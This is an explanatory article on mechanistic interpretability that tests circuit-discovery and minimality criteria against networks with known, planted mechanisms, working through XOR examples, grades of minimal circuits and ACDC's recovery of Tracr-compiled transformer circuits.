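# Testing compression and minimality criteria on neural networks with known mechanisms

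## What it means to plant a mechanism and look for the shortest explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, step by step. A neural network is a large function made of simple units in layers, and training sets the strengths of the connections between units (the weights, or parameters). Because no programmer writes the computation down, researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards, and usually several reconstructions fit the network's behaviour about equally well.

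Researchers often choose among explanations of a neural network by size, looking for the one with the fewest parts, or the shortest statement, that still reproduces what the network does. They assume that the network implements this compact explanation, which is hard to check on an ordinary network. So they turn to networks whose inner workings they already know. They write, train or design a computation into a network (the planted mechanism), run a method on the network as if they knew nothing about it, and compare the result with what they planted. If the method returns something else, it may have failed, or it may have found a compact alternative, meaning an explanation that differs from the planted mechanism but is at least as small and as faithful.

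### One behaviour, two computations

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- the OR–NAND form: AND(OR(a, b), NAND(a, b)), or "at least one is on, and not both are on";
- the AND-NOT form: OR(a AND NOT b, NOT a AND b), or "only a is on, or only b is on".

Each takes three gates if negated inputs are free.

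| a | b | OR(a, b) | NAND(a, b) | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give the same last column, but their intermediate values differ. In the OR–NAND form, the intermediate values are identical for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so after that step the computation no longer records which input was on. The AND-NOT form keeps those two cases apart and merges (0, 0) with (1, 1). The two formulas therefore give opposite answers to whether a network keeps track of which input was on, and counting gates wouldn't show which answer is right.

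This also happens in real networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on XOR and listed 56 formulas for it, built from AND, OR and negation and at most three levels deep. They then looked for neurons whose values could represent each formula's intermediate gates, even after they swapped in values from other inputs. In one example network, four formulas passed this test. One was the OR–NAND form, and either of two neurons could represent its OR gate. They conclude that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. They had also trained these networks in the ordinary way, so they had no known mechanism to check the four formulas against.

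### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

To make such comparisons, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are its components (such as single neurons or whole blocks of a layer), and the edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit, which means removing those components' contributions, and checks whether the output changes.

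An experimenter can remove a contribution by setting it to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with the value it takes on some other input (an interchange or resample ablation). In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) favour the last method, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a network into states far from any it would actually reach.

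Ablation can distinguish explanations that input–output testing cannot. Setting either intermediate gate of the OR–NAND form to zero makes the output 0 on every input. Setting "a AND NOT b" to zero in the AND-NOT form leaves the output correct on (0, 1) and wrong only on (1, 0).

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives nearly the same outputs as the network when run in its place. For a circuit with yes-or-no outputs, one can count the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. Parameter faithfulness applies to a different family of methods, parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into parameter components and treats each one as a candidate mechanism. Each component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. A decomposition is parameter-faithful if its components add up to the network's weights.

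Neither property guarantees a good explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Each training input gets its own component, chosen so that this component alone produces the network's output on that input. One leftover component, declared unimportant on every input, makes the components add up to the network's true weights. The result matches every training output and needs only one component per input, but it is a lookup table of the training data that somebody could construct without looking inside the network. To exclude it, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the components supposedly irrelevant to an input be removable in any combination, not only all at once. The lookup table fails this test because when only some of the components for other inputs are removed, the remaining ones disturb the output.

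Minimality means using as few parts as possible, but the two families also apply this differently. A circuit is minimal over a whole task, whereas a parameter decomposition is minimal on each input, so a decomposition into a thousand components may count as very economical if each input needs only three. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the view that smaller circuits are easier to interpret as a common convention, and they distinguish four grades of minimality. Parameter decomposition also requires simplicity, meaning that each component should span few layers and have low rank (few independent directions) within each weight matrix.

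### The minimum description length principle

Counting parts is a crude measure of an explanation's size because parts vary in size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) separates parsimony, which it measures by sparsity, from conciseness, which it measures by description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation under a chosen code.

The choice of code can change which formula is shortest, even when the network stays the same. The two XOR formulas tie only if negated inputs don't count as gates. If each NOT counts as one gate and NAND still counts as a single gate, the OR–NAND form still has three gates, but the AND-NOT form has five.

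The minimum description length principle comes from statistics. To choose a model M for some data D, minimise the total

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data for somebody who already has the model. A model that is too simple leaves a lot to correct, and one that is too elaborate costs more to state than it saves. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, carry this over to neural networks by treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. L(M) then measures the explanation's complexity, and L(D | M) its unfaithfulness, as the cost of correcting it until it matches the network.

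They go on to pull the two terms apart. A statistician works from noisy data and has to trade fit against complexity, but an interpretability researcher has the network itself and can compute exactly how far an explanation departs from it. So one can fix a tolerance ε and look for the least complex explanation within it:

minimise L(E) subject to d(f, E) ≤ ε,

where f is the network, E the explanation and d some measure of the distance between their outputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) puts the steps in the same order: first find the models that approximate the network closely, then take the low-complexity ones among them as explanations.

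The two versions can select different explanations. Suppose a network has given 1,000 yes-or-no outputs. A rough explanation takes 40 bits to state and gets 990 of them right. Identifying one output in 1,000 takes about ten bits, so listing the ten exceptions adds about 100 bits, for a total of about 140. A fuller explanation takes 120 bits and gets every output right. The two-part sum selects the fuller explanation because its total is lower. The constrained version, with a tolerance of one per cent, selects the rough one because it takes only 40 bits to state. If the planted mechanism has a branch that only matters on those ten inputs, a method with that tolerance will leave the branch out, as its criterion allows.

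Researchers must also choose what to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues shorten the description of the weights a network uses on each input, but acknowledge that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation those weights perform. They regard a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem. Gauderis and colleagues add that complexity depends partly on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

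### Four ways to obtain a known answer

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write it as a human-readable program and compile that program into a network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

Most compiled weights are zero, though, which makes them look rather artificial. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore get the weights by training a network to match a circuit they chose. During training, they swap in values from another input at matching places in the circuit and the network, and penalise the network when the two outputs differ. They also penalise it when a swap at a network node outside the circuit changes the network's output.

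An experimenter can write the weights of a very small network by hand. In the two networks described here, each unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is above zero, and 0 otherwise. In the OR–NAND form, the hidden units compute a + b − 0.5 and 1.5 − a − b, and the output unit computes h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units' outputs. In the AND-NOT form, the hidden units compute a − b − 0.5 and b − a − 0.5, and the output unit computes h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. Both networks compute XOR perfectly, using six weights and three constants. Because the experimenter knows which formula the network contains, they can check whether a method returns that formula or the other.

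Training a toy model on designed features gives weaker knowledge of the mechanisms, because the experimenters control the data and the task but not the weights. They might generate inputs from a handful of independent quantities, each usually zero, and train a small network to reproduce them. They would infer from this design that the network has one mechanism per quantity, but training could in principle produce a different arrangement that works as well.

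### Scoring what a method finds

With a planted circuit in hand, each edge of the network is either in it or not, and recovery becomes a classification problem. Say a network has ten edges, four of them planted. A method ranks all ten from most to least important, and the ranking comes out as follows, with P for a planted edge and N for any other:

P P N P N N P N N N

Getting a circuit from this requires choosing a cut-off. Precision is the share of kept edges that are planted. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of planted edges that the method keeps. The false positive rate is the share of unplanted edges that it keeps.

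| Edges kept | Planted edges among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/6 = 0.00 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Top 7 | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, ROC AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen planted edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge that was not planted. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs here, and the planted edge ranks higher in 20 of them, so the area is 20/24, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

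ROC AUC can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is a small part of a large network. Conmy and colleagues count 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and their algorithm kept 68 of them for one task. If a planted circuit of 68 edges were in a graph of that size, a method could find all of them with a false positive rate of one per cent and still include about 320 wrong edges, which would make its precision about 18 per cent.

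These scores also measure only agreement with the planted circuit, so a compact circuit that uses different edges gets a low score even if it reproduces every output.

### Three reasons for a miss

A method may fail to return the planted mechanism because a different explanation satisfies its criterion better, in which case even a perfect search would miss the planted one. For example, if the planted mechanism is the AND-NOT form and the criterion penalises negations, the optimum is the OR–NAND form. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, provide a less artificial example. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that optimising only for accuracy and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries, since with enough entries a single one can describe each input. Minimising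 description length counters this, because picking one entry out of 1,024 takes ten bits while picking one out of 16 takes four.

The search may also miss the explanation that scores best on the criterion. Trying every subgraph is infeasible in all but the smallest networks, so many methods delete parts one at a time and keep each deletion that does no harm. Hadad and colleagues show that such a search can stop too early, because every single deletion may break the circuit even though deleting two parts together would leave it intact. This can happen when two parts cancel each other out. The order of deletion can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues report in one case.

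Scoring the planted mechanism with the method's own criterion distinguishes these two faults. If the planted mechanism scores better than the explanation the method returned, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the criterion is at fault, and a better search won't help.

Both diagnoses depend on the answer key being right, and sometimes it isn't. Gupta and colleagues found that when they trained networks without the extra penalty on nodes outside the circuit, those nodes still affected the output, so the intended circuit was incomplete. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions and found that one of them still did its task almost perfectly but encoded an intermediate variable differently from the program.

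The correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a compiled network in which one edge carries only information about position in the sequence. Setting that edge to zero removes information the network needs, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another input removes nothing, since positions are the same in both inputs, so the edge is left out. This probably partly explains why the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues did poorly on two compiled networks when it used values from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

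If the answer key for a compiled or hand-written network is wrong, someone can correct it by checking the weights. That isn't possible for a toy model trained on designed features, because the key is itself a hypothesis about what training produced. If a method's result differs from the key, either could be wrong.

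## Four meanings of a minimal circuit, and how many circuits qualify

A minimal circuit ought to contain nothing superfluous, but there are weaker and stronger ways to check this, and a circuit can pass a weak check while carrying parts it could do without. The four grades of minimality that Hadad and colleagues distinguish all presuppose a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, and removing a part "breaks" a circuit if the circuit then fails that test. A faithful circuit is:

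- quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal breaks it;
- locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it;
- subset-minimal if removing any part or any group of parts breaks it;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts.

### Sixteen faithful circuits in a six-node network

The paper's running example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of those nodes equals x₂ for all four input combinations.

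The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one node breaks it. Without v₁, the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is always 0. If only v₂ or only v₃ is removed, the output is x₁ XOR x₂. But the circuit isn't subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right output by itself.

The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂ and neither node alone gives x₂. It still uses two nodes, although v₁ alone would be enough.

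The network has only 64 subsets of nodes, few enough to check by hand, and 16 of them are faithful.

| Grade | How many of the 16 qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | the whole network |
| Locally minimal | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v₁} |

Quasi-minimality excludes nothing here. Local minimality isn't much of a safeguard either, since it admits {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, in which four of the five nodes are superfluous. (Hadad and colleagues offer this circuit as one that is only quasi-minimal, but it meets their definition of local minimality, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output.)

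The smallest circuit also shares no node with {v₂, v₄}. If an experimenter had planted the computation in v₂ and v₄, and the other nodes had arisen as a by-product of training, a perfect search for the smallest circuit would return v₁ and recover none of the planted nodes.

### What greedy pruning guarantees

Greedy pruning deletes parts one at a time whenever the circuit stays faithful without them. On the six-node network, it deletes only v₆ and returns the other five nodes, regardless of the order in which it tries them.

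Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of such a search over the parts always goes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, and that repeating the passes until no single part can be deleted leads to a locally minimal circuit. Neither procedure guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

Pruning gets stuck because faithfulness in this network is not monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit can break it. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} is. If faithfulness is monotonic, a single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the result contained a smaller faithful circuit, and take any part outside that smaller circuit. When the search tested that part, deleting it would have left a circuit that still contained the smaller one. That circuit would have been faithful by monotonicity, so the search would have deleted the part.

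A stricter test than setting the removed parts to zero can make faithfulness monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when parts are put back. The test requires the output to stay within a tolerance for every value the removed parts could take over a range of inputs, including mixtures of values from different inputs. Putting a part back then only fixes it at a value the test already covered.

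Checking a whole continuous range requires formal verification software, which is slow. Hadad and colleagues tested a simpler version on small image classifiers. They set the removed parts to zero and required only that the circuit stay faithful under slight changes to the input image. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, pruning against a sample of images took 0.3 seconds and gave circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, while pruning against the verified condition took about 10 minutes and gave 15.8 neurons. Only 19 per cent of the circuits from the first method met the verified condition. The sampled circuits were smaller on all four datasets, probably at least partly because the test was easier to pass.

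### What the smallest circuit costs

A subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary, as {v₂, v₄} was. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find smaller circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. In one of their problems, the solver receives a network, a single input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

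The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Accepting a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help in general either, because Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of efficient approximation for many of their problems, including approximations guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. These are worst-case results, so particular networks could still be easy.

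They propose quasi-minimality as a substitute that is easier to compute. Their procedure lists the parts in some order and deletes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the procedure deletes more of the list, and if not, it deletes less. Each step halves the stretch of the list left to search. The search ends at a part whose deletion makes the circuit unfaithful. For scale, the last column below uses the 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues count in GPT-2 Small.

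| Procedure | Guaranteed grade | Faithfulness tests for n parts | For n = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | subset-minimal, if faithfulness is monotonic | n | 32,000 |
| Repeated greedy passes | locally minimal | up to n(n + 1)/2 | about 512 million |
| Trying every subgraph | cardinally minimal | 2ⁿ | a number of more than 9,600 digits |

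Hadad and colleagues offer a more feasible way to find the smallest circuit when faithfulness is monotonic. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, and the smallest set of parts that does so is a smallest faithful circuit.

The two hand-written XOR networks from the introduction illustrate this when they share an output unit. Call the OR and NAND units h₁ and h₂, and the two AND-NOT units h₃ and h₄. The output is 1 when h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄ − 1.5 is above zero. With removed units set to zero, seven of the 16 subsets of hidden units compute XOR correctly, and faithfulness is monotonic. Breaking the network requires removing at least one unit from each formula, so the smallest blocking sets are {h₁, h₃}, {h₁, h₄}, {h₂, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}. Only the pairs {h₁, h₂}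 and {h₃, h₄} contain at least one unit from every blocking set.

Preferring the smallest circuit removes five of the seven candidates and leaves a tie between the OR–NAND form and the AND-NOT form. Greedy pruning keeps the AND-NOT form if it tries deleting h₁ and h₂ first, and the OR–NAND form if it tries h₃ and h₄ first.

Finding the smallest set that meets every blocking set is a hard problem, though existing solvers often manage it. Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets of up to three parts in their image classifiers, but even a partial list gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs the greedily pruned circuit matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit existed, though there may have been others of the same size.

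### Counting rivals in trained networks

An experimenter can build a network to have ties, so we can't tell from these examples how common ties are after ordinary training. Méloux and colleagues studied this question in XOR networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. They call a circuit perfect if it makes no errors on the task. Several different circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several logical interpretations, with the same neurons standing for different gates.

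Circuit size can help only with the first kind of ambiguity. Two interpretations of one circuit use the same neurons and connections, so any count of parts is the same for both. A description-length criterion might separate them, but the result would depend on the choice of code, such as how many bits it assigns to a NOT gate. Without a planted circuit for comparison, the enumeration counts the candidates but can't show which is true.

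Experimenters can also count exhaustively in language models if they first narrow the search to a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their values with the ones they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then measured the effect of overwriting each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

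These subsets differ from the circuits above because they have to change the model's answer, not reproduce it. The same grades of minimality apply, and a set can pass a weaker one while containing a smaller subset that also changes the answer. Yavuz first checked minimality by removing one neuron at a time, and later corrected this to require that no smaller subset within the set change the answer.

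Overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models of one to two billion parameters. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two minimal subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest effective subsets had four neurons, and Yavuz confirmed four different ones by letting the model write out its answer. Choosing the smallest subset would leave at least those four tied, although they all contain the same two neurons.

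Disjoint alternatives were more common where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin and in 4 of the 13 with a large one, but Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. With a small margin, many weak nudges are enough to change the answer, so the number of alternatives partly reflects how easy the test is to pass. The counts also cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question, a selection that favours neurons with strong individual effects. Including other neurons might have revealed more alternatives.

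### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or lets somebody manipulate it successfully. If uniqueness is essential, for example because people want a sense of understanding, the field needs stricter criteria. They also point to a framework in which several complementary kinds of evidence should support the same explanation.

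However, a circuit can be enough to predict a network's behaviour but not to manipulate it. In the combined XOR network, the OR–NAND circuit predicts every output correctly, but removing its two units does not disable XOR, because the network still computes it with the other two. Adolfi and colleagues separate these uses by distinguishing sufficient circuits, which reproduce a behaviour in isolation, from necessary circuits, which consist of the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. The combined network's two minimal circuits share no hidden units, so no hidden unit is necessary, which a search for one smallest sufficient circuit would not reveal.

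Others see the multiplicity as a serious defect. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that different ways of doing the analysis can yield distinct circuits for the same behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' argument that explanations need not be unique, and considers what happens when someone submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence about a model. It varies seven defensible analytic choices and concludes that the evidence is not robust to these changes.

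*Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether its circuits carried out the same computation despite having different parts, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. It may therefore matter which one the regulator receives. This is also a problem for the pragmatic view, since circuits that behave differently can't all be equally good guides to the network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two networks share an algorithm without choosing an explanation of what that algorithm is. Their method makes altered versions of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then checks whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own altered versions more than it resembles the other network's. If this comparison doesn't distinguish the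 two networks, their score is near 1.

To test the method on planted mechanisms, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of each transformer to keep the same algorithm. Variants of the same program scored high against one another. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average against one another, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs.

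So the method could distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, in a setting where Sun and Toneva knew which networks shared an algorithm. To use it on an ordinary language model, researchers first need a circuit that specifies which components the method may alter. If several circuits qualify, they still have to choose among them.

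## Compiled transformers: finding the smallest circuit in a program turned into weights

A compiler can turn a program into a transformer without any training, so the people who use it know what every weight is for. Compiled networks are therefore the best place to check whether a search for a small circuit finds the circuit the compiler put there. The tests below all use Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. In most of them, the search recovered the complete circuit. The clearest failure came from a disagreement about which circuit was correct.

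### From three lines of code to a transformer

Tracr takes programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A transformer keeps a vector for each input token, and its layers read from these vectors and add to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately.

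RASP's instructions follow the same division. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using values from other positions, as an MLP does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions and averages some value over them, as an attention head does.

The main example of Lindner and colleagues computes, at each position, what proportion of the tokens so far are "x":

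```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input x a c x, the variables take these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
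| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles this in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph in which is_x depends on the tokens and frac_prevs depends on is_x and the positions. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. If the maximum length is three, for example, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

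In the third step, Tracr translates each operation into a block of weights from a hand-built library. The line that computes is_x becomes an MLP. The other two lines become one attention head. The select line determines which positions attend to which, and the aggregate line determines what the head copies from them and where it writes the result. A real attention head can't ignore a position completely, because the softmax that produces its weights never gives exactly zero. Tracr therefore multiplies the attention scores by 100, so that the selected positions share practically all the weight equally. At the third position of x a c x, the head gives a weight of one-third to each of the first three tokens and outputs the average of 1, 0 and 0, which is 1/3.

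The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and MLP layers and always start with attention, but this program needs its MLP first. The compiled network therefore starts with an idle attention layer and ends with an idle MLP, which completes the second pair.

In the fifth step, which matters most for the tests, Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and reserves them throughout the network. The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The sixth step fills in the weight matrices.

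Four connections do all the work in the finished network:

- from the input to the first MLP, carrying the tokens;
- from the first MLP to the second attention layer, carrying is_x;
- from the input to the second attention layer, carrying the positions;
- from the second attention layer to the output, carrying frac_prevs.

Conmy and colleagues call this task x-proportion. They count ten edges in the same circuit because their graph has separate nodes for an attention head's queries, keys and values.

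### How ACDC prunes a network

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues is called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), and it makes a single greedy pass over the edges. It begins with the whole network as its circuit and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from the latest layers. It ablates the edge and measures how far the circuit's output now lies from the full network's output. If

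D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ,

ACDC permanently deletes an edge if removing it increases D(G, H) by less than τ, and otherwise restores it. Here G is the full network, H is the current circuit, τ is a threshold that the user chooses, and D measures the distance between their outputs. For language models, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The compiled networks don't output probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the squared distance between the outputs.

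An edge stays in the circuit only if deleting it would move the circuit's output at least τ further from the network's. A higher τ gives a smaller and less faithful circuit. Each deletion is compared only with the circuit just before it, so small losses can add up, and a thousand deletions that each add slightly less than τ can leave the circuit almost 1,000τ away from the network. Unused edges in a compiled network don't cause this problem, because deleting them changes nothing.

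The x-proportion network is small enough that one can work out by hand what ACDC would measure. The table shows the network's output on x a c x after removing each of the four working edges, replacing the removed contribution first with zeros and then with the values from another input, a x x c. The correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

| Edge removed | Output with zeros | Mean squared error | Output with values from a x x c | Mean squared error |
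|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first MLP | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.28 |
| First MLP to second attention | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.28 |
| Second attention to output | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.28 |
| Input to second attention | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0.10 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0 |

In the last row, the head has no positional information, so it can't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones and spreads its attention evenly over the whole sequence. Tracr adds a start marker to every input, which makes five positions, two of them containing an x. The head therefore outputs 2/5 at every position.

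When zeros replace the values carried by deleted edges, deleting a working edge worsens the score by at least 0.10 on this input, and deleting any other edge doesn't change it. Any threshold between 0 and 0.10 therefore returns exactly the planted circuit.

### Recovery on two programs

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the x-proportion network and on a three-layer compiled network that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15 edges. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. They say this happened at any threshold above zero, presumably within the range they tried, since a high enough threshold would delete everything. At the level of individual neurons, ACDC again kept only the parts that the programs use.

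The results were much worse with values from other inputs. The tests also included two older methods, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty on the number kept. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and keeps the top ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for edges.

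| Method | x-proportion, zeros | x-proportion, other inputs | Reversal, zeros | Reversal, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.829 | 0.525 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

(The text of the paper ranks ACDC first on reversal when it uses other inputs, which doesn't match these figures.)

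Subnetwork probing did better than its edge scores suggest. With zero ablation, it identified the right nodes perfectly in both networks. But it selects only nodes, and Conmy and colleagues turned its selection into a circuit by adding every edge between two selected nodes. In the x-proportion network, this would include an edge straight from the input to the output, which contributes nothing to the answer. The method could not exclude that edge, so these errors don't show that its criterion favors a different explanation.

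ACDC could score an area of 0.2, which is worse than random guessing, without having ranked the edges backwards. This is because Conmy and colleagues draw their curves pessimistically. Between two circuits that a method returned, they assume that it would add all the wrong edges before any right ones. A method that found three of the 15 planted edges, added no wrong ones, and returned no larger circuit except the whole network would score 3/15, or 0.2. Its circuit would be correct but very incomplete, and there is good reason to expect such a circuit here.

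### One network, two correct circuits

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* attributes the poor scores to the answer key. In the x-proportion network, the disputed edge runs from the input to the second attention layer and carries only positions. Positions are the same in every input, so removing the edge changes the output under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

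So the network has two correct circuits, because all four edges are necessary under zero ablation but only three are under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had scored every run against the zero-ablation circuit, including the runs that used resample ablation. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored each run against the circuit for the ablation it used, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all recovered the circuits of both programs perfectly. It also adapted the last two methods to choose edges directly, which removed the other source of error.

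Of the three possible causes of a miss, we can rule out a failed search here. Under resample ablation, the three-edge circuit reproduces the output as well as the four-edge one and is smaller, so a criterion that favours small circuits should select it. The miss arose because the answer key was for a different test. The three-edge circuit isn't really a rival account of the network, because everything in it is also in the program. But it leaves out the only input to the program's second line, so somebody who had only this circuit would see a head averaging over earlier tokens but not how the head identifies them.

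List reversal probably shows the effect more strongly. The natural way to reverse a list in RASP is to count its length, calculate the mirror image of each position, and copy the token from there. If all the lists are the same length, the first two steps give the same results every time. Tracr counts with a head that writes 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of tokens selected, so for a list of four tokens it would write 1/5 whatever the tokens are. A search using resample ablation could then delete the counting and mirroring steps and keep only the path that carries the tokens. This would fit the low score on reversal.

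The mismatch between ablation and answer key may not fully explain ACDC's low scores in the original runs. Conmy and colleagues had noticed that resample ablation misses parts that depend only on position, and they say they addressed this by scrambling the positional information in the substitute inputs. The disputed edge should then have mattered, and ACDC should have kept it, but ACDC's scores stayed low. The later experiments still show that these methods can find the whole circuit once the ablation and the answer key agree.

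Zero ablation can do worse on a trained network. In a well-known task for GPT-2 Small, a sentence names two people and breaks off just as one of them gives something away, and the model has to supply the other's name. On this task, the area under the curve for ACDC fell from 0.869 to 0.539 when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from other inputs. Zeros probably suit compiled networks because Tracr gives each variable its own directions, so a zero there means that the variable is absent, whereas a vector of zeros has no such meaning in a trained network.

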